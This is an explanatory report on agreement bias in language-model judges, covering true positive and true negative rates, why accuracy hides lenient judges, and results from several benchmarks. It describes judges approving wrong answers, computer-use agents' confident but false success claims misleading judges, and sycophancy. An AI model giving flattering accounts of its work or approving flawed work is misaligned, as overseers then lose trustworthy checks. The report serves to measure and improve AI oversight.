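# Agreement bias in language-model judges: measuring it by separate accuracy on correct and incorrect answers

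## What is a language-model judge, and what does it mean for one to agree too readily?

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades answers. It receives a task and an answer, and returns a verdict on the answer. Researchers also call the model a validator, verifier or evaluator, and they call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The answer usually comes from another language model, called the generator. The same model can be a generator in one test and a judge in another, and some studies have models judge their own output.

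Many tests don't need a judge. A short script can mark a multiple-choice exam, and many programming exercises come with unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code and check the result. Tasks with many acceptable answers are harder to grade automatically. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studies one such task, writing feedback for high-school students whose Python programs contain mistakes. Two good pieces of feedback on the same program may share almost no words, so a script can't grade them by comparing them with an answer key.

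People can grade such answers, but slowly. Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling the feedback of five models on 366 student programs took 200 person-hours. Grading takes more work when the answer is a set of files. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a long task, on the sort of work that junior investment bankers do. Two practising bankers checked each agent's spreadsheets and slides against a list of criteria, typically about a hundred per task, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Companies release new models every few weeks, and few teams could repeat such checks for each new version.

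A judge can grade the same material quickly and cheaply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on the practice, lists scalability and explainability as advantages, the latter because a judge can write out reasons along with its grade. Developers use the grades to compare models, as the reward signal when they train a model further, and to select recorded attempts at a task that are good enough to learn from.

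### What a judge receives and returns

The judge receives at least the task and the answer. It often also receives a grading guide that spells out what counts as correct, an explanation of the answer, or both. The explanation may be the reasoning that led to the answer or a justification that the generator wrote afterwards. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the explanation as a separate input so that they can change it while keeping the question and answer fixed.

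When a judge evaluates an agent, its input may be a record of everything the agent did. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to put the cheapest opaque phone case into an online shopping cart. The judge receives the task and the agent's actions and screenshots, and has to decide whether the right case ended up in the cart. Judges vary a good deal in how much they can access. Among the systems that Dücker and colleagues compare, one receives the agent's record but not the finished files, so it can't check a formula in a finished spreadsheet, while another can open the files and run calculations on them.

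One possible input changes the job altogether, and that is a reference answer, an answer already known to be correct. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the arrangement as

v = LLM(q, r, c)

where q is the question, r the reference answer, c the candidate answer and v the verdict. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia, the reference is "Canberra" and the candidate is "Sydney". The judge only has to see that the two don't match. This is reference-based judging. In reference-free judging there is no r, and the judge has to establish for itself that Sydney is wrong, from whatever the model absorbed in training or from other material in front of it, such as an image. Reference-free judging is common for open-ended tasks because, as Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, observe, a known correct answer is often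 unavailable. If developers had one for every question they would have less need of a judge.

Judges also vary in what they output. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists numerical scores, labels, rankings, preferences and written rationales. Three forms are especially common: an accept or reject, a score, and a choice between two answers. A cut-off turns a score into an accept or reject. For instance, Cai and colleagues have their judges choose among four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", then count the lower two as rejections and the upper two as acceptances.

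A judge that chooses between two answers may prefer one even when both are wrong, so its preference doesn't show whether either is right. Jain and colleagues used valid-or-invalid verdicts instead of rankings because a ranking can obscure how often a generator is correct. The rest of this report likewise considers agreeing too readily only in judges that mark single answers right or wrong.

### One line of code, two pieces of feedback

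Jain and colleagues include a worked example in the instructions to their judges, and it is small enough to follow all the way through. A student has two variables, x and y, and must exchange their values, so that whatever x held at the start ends up in y and whatever y held ends up in x. The student's program contains this line:

`x, y = x, y`

Python evaluates the right-hand side first, then assigns the values in order to the names on the left. If x is 3 and y is 7, the right-hand side is the pair 3, 7, so the line runs without an error but leaves both values unchanged. `x, y = y, x` swaps them.

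The judge in this set-up receives the exercise description, the student's program, the test results, and the generator's corrected program and feedback. The instructions describe the generator as a teaching assistant whose feedback may be invalid. The judge must find the student's mistakes, compare the student's program with the corrected one, and then label each piece of feedback "valid" or "invalid" with a short analysis. This is reference-free judging, because the corrected program comes from the same generator whose feedback is under review, and no expert has approved it.

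Now take two pieces of feedback that a generator might write about the line (both are illustrations, not items from the study).

- Feedback A: "This line gives each variable the value it already has. Write `x, y = y, x` instead."
- Feedback B: "This line gives each variable the value it already has. Write `x = y` instead, and `y = x` on the line below."

A is correct. B begins with the same correct diagnosis, but its two lines only look like a swap. The first sets x to 7, overwriting the 3, and the second copies the 7 back into y, so both variables end up as 7. A student who follows B replaces the old bug with a new one. Jain and colleagues mention this combination of a sound diagnosis and a failed fix as one of the things that make feedback hard to judge.

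The judge can accept or reject each piece, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback A (correct) | True positive | False negative |
| Feedback B (wrong) | False positive | True negative |

"Positive" means that the judge calls an answer correct, and "true" or "false" means that this verdict is right or wrong. A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. After a false positive, the student receives bad advice that the judge has approved, and after a false negative, the student misses good advice.

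### The two rates

One verdict on one piece of feedback reveals very little about a judge. Over many verdicts, two shares summarise its behaviour. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. In terms of the four outcomes:

TPR = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

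TNR = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)

Suppose a judge grades 20 correct pieces of feedback like A and 20 wrong ones like B. It accepts 19 of the correct ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct feedback it accepts, is 19 out of 20, or 95%. Its true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong feedback it rejects, is 6 out of 20, or 30%. A judge can do very well on one rate and badly on the other because each is calculated from a separate set of feedback. A judge that accepted everything would have a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%.

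Other papers use different names for the same quantities. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the medical-testing terms sensitivity for the TPR and specificity for the TNR. Cai and colleagues report a correct rejection rate, which is the TNR, and an incorrect rejection rate, which is 100% minus the TPR. Dücker and colleagues reverse the convention and treat an unmet criterion as the positive case, so "recall" in their main measure corresponds to the TNR.

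Computing either rate requires knowing which answers are correct. Jain and colleagues relied on human experts for this. Cai and colleagues used the recorded answers in existing datasets and hid them from the judge. Andrade and colleagues used scripts with direct access to the state of the website or computer, after fixing errors in some of them. If an answer is mislabeled, a judge that assesses it correctly is marked wrong.

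### Agreeableness bias and its other names

Jain and colleagues call a high TPR combined with a low TNR *agreeableness bias*. There is no fixed cut-off for where the bias begins, but the judge in the example, with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 30%, clearly shows it.

A high acceptance rate alone does not show that a judge agrees too readily. If a generator is right 95 times in 100, even a perfect judge accepts 95 of its answers. Whether a judge agrees too readily depends on how many of the five incorrect answers it accepts.

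The term also describes only a judge's verdicts, not their cause. Two judges might both accept feedback B for different reasons. One may have failed to work out that both variables end up as 7. The other may have worked this out in its analysis but still labelled the feedback valid because of the feedback's diagnosis. Both errors have the same effect on the TNR, but a developer would probably have to fix them in different ways.

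Other names for the pattern have overlapping but not identical meanings. Andrade and colleagues use *agreement bias* to mean a tendency to approve flawed behaviour by agents. Kranti and Vajjala call judges "too generous" when they give credit for incorrect answers. *Over-acceptance* is perhaps the plainest term, and it can refer to either a single false positive or a tendency to make such errors. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for agents that operate computers, sorts individual mistakes into "over-accepts" and "over-rejects" and calls the overall tendency to accept a leniency bias.

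*Leniency bias* has a narrower technical meaning as well. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, start from a simple model of how verdicts come about. With probability P<sub>c</sub> the judge applies the grading criteria and gets the verdict right. Otherwise its verdict has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct, and it returns "correct" with probability P<sub>+</sub>. A lenient judge is one with a high P<sub>+</sub>. The two rates follow directly:

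TPR = P<sub>c</sub> + (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>

TNR = P<sub>c</sub> + (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>+</sub>)

The equations fit the judge with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 30% when P<sub>c</sub> is 0.25 and P<sub>+</sub> is about 0.93. If they describe how the judge works, it assesses a quarter of the answers and accepts nearly all the rest without assessing them. It may or may not work this way. The good fit is no evidence that it does, because some pair of values will fit any judge whose two rates add up to more than 100%, however it reaches its verdicts.

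*Positive bias* is the most ambiguous of the names. Jain and colleagues use it for the same gap between TPR and TNR. Lee and colleagues use it in the usual statistical sense, to mean that the share of answers the judge accepts is, on average, higher than the share that are correct. A judge that accepts too readily will often show both. But false positives raise the accepted share and false negatives lower it, and when almost every answer is correct, there are few wrong ones to accept by mistake. The judge in the example would then accept a slightly smaller share of answers than are correct, despite its low TNR.

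The term *default-accept bias* suggests that the judge starts from acceptance and rejects an answer only when something specific counts against it. The two rates can't confirm that this is how the judge works. Survey researchers have an older, related concept called acquiescence bias, which is a respondent's tendency to endorse whatever statement a question contains. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examines this tendency in language models. Many survey statements concern opinions or personality and have no correct answer, so there may be no wrong answers from which to compute a TNR.

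The everyday word for agreeing too readily is sycophancy. In research on language models, it usually means a model's tendency to side with what the user seems to believe or want to hear, even when that is wrong. Typically, a model answers a question correctly, then gives up the correct answer when the user objects. We can't tell from a low TNR alone whether a judge that accepts feedback B is doing the same thing.

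## Why does overall accuracy hide the failure, and how does splitting it show it?

People who check a judge usually compare its verdicts with human labels and report how often the two match. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and observe that validation in practice still relies on this raw agreement. When verdicts only mark answers as right or wrong, raw agreement is the same as overall accuracy. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) examined 13 studies that reported agreement with experts and found a median of 83%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were right. If the verdicts only marked answers as right or wrong, and 90% of the answers were right, a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 90%.

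### One judge, two mixes of answers

Jain and colleagues found TPRs above 96% and TNRs below 25% for most of the 14 models they tried as judges. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% grades 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The judge reaches the correct verdict 864 + 25 = 889 times, so its accuracy is 88.9%. A program that accepts every answer would be correct 900 times, for an accuracy of 90%. The judge does worse because it rejects 36 right answers while catching only 25 wrong ones.

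Accuracy is a weighted average of the two rates, and the weights are the shares of right and wrong answers. If θ is the true pass rate, the share of the generator's answers that are correct, then

accuracy = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × TNR

At θ = 0.9, the TPR counts nine times as much as the TNR, so if the judge stopped catching wrong answers altogether, its accuracy would fall by only 2.5 points. On a set of 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, the same judge accepts 480 of the right answers and rejects 125 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy drops to 60.5%, although the judge hasn't changed. The formula also shows that accepting every answer is more accurate than using this judge whenever more than 86.2% of the answers are right.

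Only about 7.5% of the feedback in Jain and colleagues' data was invalid, and they note that high overall accuracy often hides the low TNR. Ranking judges by accuracy can also mislead. Among their judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, and the lowest TPR, 83.8%. A judge with those rates would be 80.8% accurate on the 900 right and 100 wrong answers. That is eight points lower than the illustrative judge, but it would catch more than twice as many of the wrong answers.

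Spot checks can mislead too. In the first mix, the illustrative judge rejects 61 answers, 36 of which are right, so a developer who read them might well conclude that the judge was too harsh. The accepted answers look fine because 92% of them are right, but 90% of all the answers in the mix are right.

### From verdicts to pass rates

Developers often run a judge to estimate a generator's pass rate. The answers that the judge accepts come from two groups. Right answers make up a share θ of the total, and the judge accepts a fraction TPR of them. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge accepts a fraction 1 − TNR of those. Adding the groups gives the pass rate that the judge should report on average:

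measured pass rate = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

For the illustrative judge, the measured pass rate is 0.96θ + 0.75(1 − θ), where θ is the fraction of the generator's answers that are right. The pass rate is 93.9% when the generator is right 90% of the time, 85.5% when it is right half the time, and 75% when it is never right.

The error at 90% is small because two larger errors partly cancel. The judge lets in 75 wrong answers and turns away 36 right ones, so it accepts 39 more than it should. The cancellation is complete when the true pass rate equals

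(1 − TNR) ÷ (2 − TPR − TNR)

which is 0.75 ÷ 0.79, or 94.9%, for this judge. Lee and colleagues derive this crossover point and show that a judge overstates pass rates below it and understates them above it. So a developer who checks the judge against human graders on a very good generator may find that the two pass rates agree almost perfectly, and learn little about how the judge would treat a worse one. Anyone who knows the TPR and TNR can also solve the equation for θ, which is the starting point for correcting the scores statistically.

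Comparisons between generators suffer in a different way. Collecting the terms in θ turns the equation into a straight line:

measured pass rate = (1 − TNR) + (TPR + TNR − 1) × θ

The slope, TPR + TNR − 1, is Youden's J. Subtracting one generator's measured pass rate from another's cancels the first term and leaves J times the true difference. The illustrative judge has a J of 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21. Two generators with true pass rates of 80% and 90% have measured pass rates of 91.8% and 93.9%, so a ten-point gap appears as 2.1 points.

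Sampling error can easily hide a gap that small. With 1,000 answers from each generator, the 95% margin of error on the measured difference is about ±2.3 points, so the developer couldn't be confident that the second generator was better. A perfect judge would show the full ten-point difference, with a margin of about ±3.1 points.

All of this assumes that the judge's two rates are the same for both generators. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) also derive J as this slope in *Balanced Accuracy*, and they point out that the assumption fails if a judge favours answers from its own model or a related one. Part of the measured difference between the generators then comes from the judge.

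### What the common scores keep and lose

Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted a single score for choosing between judges. They set three criteria for it:

- The score shouldn't change when the share of right answers in the test set changes.
- Its meaning shouldn't depend on which class the researchers call "positive".
- It should reflect performance on both classes.

J meets all three. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) traces it to Peirce in 1884 and Youden in 1950. A judge whose verdicts ignore correctness has a J of 0, a perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that is wrong more often than chance has a negative J.

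Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the TNR. It equals (J + 1) ÷ 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting it because it uses the familiar scale from 0 to 100%, on which a judge that ignores correctness scores 50%. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of programs that check the work of AI agents, instead rescales balanced accuracy so that constant verdicts score 0 and perfect ones score 100, which is J in percent.

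The table below compares the scores. The last column uses the two rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | Illustrative judge, 900 right and 100 wrong | Illustrative judge, 500 right and 500 wrong | Accepting everything, 900 right and 100 wrong | Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates, 900 right and 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.9% | 60.5% | 90.0% | 80.8% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
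| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.5% | 60.5% | 50.0% | 68.7% |
| Youden's J | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.37 |

F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. In terms of counts it is

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. True negatives don't appear in the formula. With 900 right answers the illustrative judge gets an F1 of 0.94, and accepting everything gets 0.95. F1 also depends on the labelling convention: if researchers count wrong answers as the positive class, the same verdicts give the same judge an F1 of 0.31. Macro-F1 averages the two versions, which removes the dependence on convention and exposes the accept-everything program. It still moves with the mix of answers, and in the table it puts the illustrative judge slightly ahead of the one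 that catches twice as many errors.

Cohen's kappa takes raw agreement and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the first mix, 90% of the answers are right and the judge accepts 93.9%. If its verdicts were unrelated to correctness, they would still match the labels 0.9 × 0.939 + 0.1 × 0.061 = 85.1% of the time. The observed 88.9% is not much better, so the failure that is hidden in overall accuracy is visible in kappa, which is 0.25.

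Kappa's weakness is that its chance term depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. On 990 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the kappa of the illustrative judge would be 0.08. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that on uneven data a worse classifier can get a higher kappa than a better one. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa from its checks on human labels because it uses deliberately uneven sets, where kappa can fall sharply even though the labellers nearly always agree. Collot and colleagues object more basically that kappa measures consistency between two fallible raters, and if the human labels are the truth, there is no second rater to correct for.

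Chicco and colleagues favour the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the labels and the verdicts when both are coded as 0 or 1. They show that it equals J multiplied by a factor that depends on the share of answers that are right and the share that the judge accepts. It is high only if the judge does well on both right and wrong answers and its acceptances and rejections are both usually correct. The second condition matters to someone acting on individual verdicts, as the 36 mistaken rejections out of 61 illustrate. But it also makes the coefficient depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. Chicco and colleagues concede that this mix is often arbitrary in a test set, and that it may then be best to ignore scores that depend on it. Researchers often add extra wrong answers when they test a judge, so the mix is arbitrary in many of these tests.

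*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked models to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, or to declare every step correct. It calculated accuracy separately on the flawed and the correct solutions and reported the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, 2ab ÷ (a + b), as F1. This is not the usual F1, and *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark of the same kind, renamed it "Balanced F1". The score is still used, for instance in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

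The harmonic mean of TPR and TNR stays close to the lower of the two, so a judge with one high rate and one low rate gets a low score. When GPT-4.1 marked individual steps in Hard2Verify, it had a TPR of 98.2% and a TNR of 14.1%, which gave a balanced accuracy of 56.2% but a harmonic mean of 24.7%. The harmonic mean can underrate such judges. The illustrative judge scores 39.7%, below the 50% for flipping a coin, even though its verdicts, unlike coin flips, carry some information.

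### How much the choice of score matters

Collot and colleagues give a case from their own work in which the scores rank two judges differently. The judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. Judge A caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. If we treat an acceptable response as a correct answer, A has a TPR of 85% and a TNR of 76%, and B has a TPR of 92% and a TNR of 57%.

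Judge B has higher accuracy than judge A, 90% to 85%, and also scores higher on F1 and macro-F1. But A has higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%, and Collot and colleagues call A the better judge.

They prefer A because they want to compare models, and even for that purpose its advantage is smaller than it looks. A has a J of 0.61 against 0.49 for B, so it makes true differences between models appear about 25% larger. But A also flags more responses, so its measured rate varies about 24% more by chance. For models with violation rates near 8.3%, the two judges would therefore detect a small difference about equally well, and A would do better only where violations were more common. If a developer wanted the violation rate itself and didn't plan to correct it, B would be better because it flags only 11.6% of the responses, while A flags 19.6%.

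A simulation by Collot and colleagues gives broader support for balanced accuracy. They generated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. They defined the best judge as the one that ordered the most pairs of models correctly. They then calculated each score on a separate labelled set and checked how often the top-scoring judge was the best one.

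| Score used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Picking at random would succeed a third of the time. The advantage of balanced accuracy grew as violations became rarer in the labelled set. The loss from using accuracy was more than twice as large in sets with under 5% violations as in evenly mixed sets.

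The order of the scores is more informative than the percentages. The simulation drew each judge's rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half of its judges were worse than a coin flip. Few developers would choose among judges like that. Their candidates are more likely to all have high TPRs but different TNRs.

### What J and balanced accuracy leave out

A judge with a TPR of 25% and a TNR of 96% also has a J of 0.21. It would reject most right answers, which is the opposite of the illustrative judge's failing, yet J and balanced accuracy are the same for both judges. The harmonic mean of TPR and TNR can also hide which way a judge errs. On one set of problems in ProcessBench, Llama-3.1-8B correctly handled 41.9% of the flawed solutions and 2.7% of the correct ones, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B managed 3.4% and 98.3%. Their harmonic means were similar, at 5.1 and 6.5.

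*Verification Mirage* (2026), which tests how well models check answers to questions about medical images, reports a second figure alongside balanced accuracy to show the direction of the errors. This figure is false positives minus false negatives, divided by the total number of answers. For the illustrative judge, it is +3.9 points on the first mix and +35.5 on the second, which equals the gap between the measured and true pass rates. It falls to zero when the true pass rate is 94.9%, but reporting the TPR and TNR side by side shows the direction at any mix.

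A single score also weights one kind of error against the other. In *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, Smits (2010) quotes Youden's original statement that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", and shows that this is true of individual errors only when the two classes are the same size. With 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, each rejected right answer lowers J by 1/900 and each accepted wrong answer lowers it by 1/100, so J treats one accepted wrong answer as equal to nine rejected right ones.

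A developer may have different priorities. On the first mix, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates mean it would accept about 46 wrong answers and reject 146 right ones, while the illustrative judge would accept 75 and reject 36. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is at least four times as bad as rejecting a right one, and the worse choice if the two errors are equally bad. Its J is higher in either case. Collot and colleagues accept the general point and advise developers to look at the error rates for each class as well as balanced accuracy.

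### Running the test

To measure split accuracy, a researcher needs a set of answers with trustworthy labels and enough wrong answers among them. Finding enough wrong answers is often harder. If 7.5% of a generator's answers are wrong, the researcher has to label about 1,330 answers to find 100 wrong ones.

Adding wrong answers is legitimate because each rate uses only one class, so the mix doesn't affect it. But the added answers need to resemble the mistakes the judge will face in use. Some benchmarks have a language model insert errors into correct solutions. Pandit and colleagues avoided this because inserted errors may not look like natural ones. Mistakes from a weaker generator are natural but may be too easy to catch. The three judges that Pandit and colleagues compared in detail all caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three generators, more readily than errors by the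 stronger two. Using several generators helps, and Zheng and colleagues used twelve for ProcessBench. Looking for wrong answers only among those the judge rejected would make the TNR 100% by construction.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as correct, because matching final answers to an answer key can label a solution with a faulty step as correct. Zheng and colleagues sorted solutions by whether the final answer matched the key, then had experts read the steps. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest competition problems.

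Careful labelling takes time. In ProcessBench, three experts labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably removes many of the hardest cases, so a judge may do better on the test than in practice. Pandit and colleagues put each solution through an initial grading, which took 90 minutes on average, and then three rounds of review.

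Careful labelling matters mainly for the true negative rate (TNR). Suppose labellers mistakenly mark 2% of the 900 right answers as wrong. The "wrong" group now contains 118 answers, 18 of which are right. A perfect judge would accept those 18, so its measured TNR would be 85%. The same number of mistakes in the group of right answers would hardly affect the true positive rate (TPR), because that group is much larger.

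Any report of the results should state which class is positive, since swapping the classes swaps the TPR and TNR. It should also state how it counts outputs with no usable verdict. About 9.7% of the outputs that Jain and colleagues collected had none, often because the format was wrong. Counting a missing verdict as a rejection inflates the TNR. *VerifierBench* keeps such cases in the totals and gives no credit for them, which lowers both rates.

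Each rate also needs its own margin of error, based on the number of answers in its class. For a rate r measured on m independent answers, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(r(1 − r) ÷ m)

The 95% margin of error for a TNR of 25% on 100 wrong answers is ±8.5 points, so the true value could plausibly lie between 16.5% and 33.5%. For a TPR of 96% on 900 right answers, the margin is ±1.3 points. The formula is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%. For example, it gives a margin of zero for a judge that rejected none of 100 wrong answers. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each class before calculating the margin. If many answers are to the same question, they aren't independent and the true margin is wider.

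When the labeling budget is fixed, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, for example ten right and ten wrong answers, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between right and wrong answers. They designed the method for estimating pass rates, where the best division depends on the generator as well as the judge. Only wrong answers help measure the TNR, and reducing its margin from ±8.5 points to ±4.2 takes 400 of them.

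## How large is the gap, and does it always run toward acceptance?

Jain and colleagues (October 2025) measured the TNR on 453 wrong answers. They took 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had submitted for 69 assignments, and asked 14 language models to correct each program with as few changes as possible and to write feedback on particular lines. One program could therefore lead to several pieces of feedback. All 14 models then judged the feedback from all 14, including their own, producing about 193,000 attempted verdicts.

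The two rates come from the six generators whose feedback human experts had labelled. The labels for GPT-4 came from an earlier dataset, and the 200 person-hours of labelling covered the other five.

| Generator | Valid feedback | Invalid feedback | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 788 | 123 | 86.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,142 | 88 | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 974 | 72 | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 953 | 66 | 93.5% |
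| Qwen Coder Plus | 830 | 64 | 92.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 833 | 40 | 95.4% |
| Total | 5,520 | 453 | 92.4% |

The experts counted feedback as valid even if it only suggested tidier code or explained the program, and such feedback makes up 16% of the valid total. Invalid feedback contained a definite error, so a judge that accepted it was not just being generous about mediocre advice. In 362 cases the suggestion was wrong, and in the other 91 the feedback referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

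Most of the 14 judges had a TNR below 25%, which means each accepted roughly 340 or more of the 453 invalid pieces. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a web page by AICET, the Singapore research group behind the study, gives a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25% for all 14 judges, but the paper reports a TPR of 83.8% and a TNR of 53.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly half of the incorrect answers, but it separated correct from incorrect answers better than the other judges did. If a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% randomly rejected enough of the answers it would have accepted to lower its TPR to 83.8%, its TNR would rise to only 34.5%, 19 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's Youden's J was 0.37, against 0.21 for that judge, so a ten-point difference in accuracy between two generators would appear as 3.7 points instead of 2.1.

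A model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which chatbot answers people prefer, was a poor guide to its TNR. Jain and colleagues found that highly rated models could have low TNRs.

The judges also tended to miss the same errors. About a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14 judges (the paper gives 26% in one place and 29% in another), and only 2% was caught by all 14. If each judge had a TNR of 20% and made its mistakes independently, only about 4% would be missed by all 14. Some of the feedback that every judge missed may be mislabelled, but mislabelling can't explain the whole gap, because a perfect judge would have a measured TNR of 25% only if three-quarters of the "invalid" pieces were really valid.

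Despite the low TNRs, the largest error any single judge made in estimating a pass rate on the six labelled generators was an underestimate of 17.6 points. The experts found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. No judge could have overstated this pass rate by more than 7.2 points, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

The study covers one kind of task, and its newest models date from 2025. The missing verdicts, 9.7% of the total, were more common among the smaller models. They could move either rate by several points, but they are too few to explain a typical gap of 70 points. All the judges received the same instructions, and the worked example in the paper ends in a "valid" verdict. An example of a rejection might have made the judges more likely to reject answers, but Jain and colleagues do not report testing this.

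GPT-4.1, one of the 14 judges, showed the same kind of gap on the mathematical steps of Hard2Verify, which is evidence that the pattern isn't limited to student programs.

### Judges of computer-use agents

*OSReward*, published in July 2026, tested 27 judges on a different task and found a smaller gap. AI agents from four model families had carried out tasks on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, in runs of up to 100 steps. Three people independently labelled each run a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The final labels were 440 successes and 579 failures. Each judge received the agent's written reasoning and actions for every step and the last five screenshots, but no reference answer, and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

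On average, the judges accepted 23% of the failed runs and rejected 7% of the successful ones. The TPR was higher than the TNR for 23 of the 27 judges. *OSReward* also reports that wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections by about three to one overall and two to one among the strongest judges, partly because there were more failed runs than successful ones. On a set with equal numbers of each, Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, would make about five wrongful acceptances for every four wrongful rejections.

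The table shows seven of the judges. The last two columns cover a subset of 284 hard runs, most of which the human labellers disagreed about.

| Judge | TPR, all runs | TNR, all runs | TPR, hard runs | TNR, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 81.8% | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
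| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.5% | 74.0% | 90.7% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o's TNR falls from 69.0% on all runs to 17.2% on the hard ones, while its TPR falls by only six points. Its rates on the hard runs are similar to those of the judges in Jain and colleagues' study. A judge's TNR therefore depends on which wrong answers it is given. *OSReward* selected many of the hard failures because their records read like those of completed tasks, so the rates in the last two columns are probably worse than a judge would achieve in ordinary use.

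Not every judge leaned toward acceptance. On the hard runs, six of the 27 judges were more accurate on failures than on successes (TNR above TPR). Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 19% of all successful runs and more than half of the hard ones. The strictest judge accepted 73.0% of successes and rejected 92.2% of failures.

*OSReward* found that two-thirds of the errors it classified were judges accepting an incomplete task. The paper suggests that judges rely on the agent's own account, so a confident closing claim of success misleads them. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions from the input lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Using a different selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point.

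The experiment shows that verdicts depend heavily on the text, but it doesn't show whether the text causes the leniency. Accuracy fell without the text, so the text helps overall. A direct test would have to change only the agent's claim of success, not its actions.

### Two studies without both rates

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on answers to mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Unlike the judges in the previous two studies, these could see a reference answer. The best judge, Phi-4, agreed with the labels 89.6% of the time. Of the top three judges' mistakes, 60–65% were wrong answers accepted as correct.

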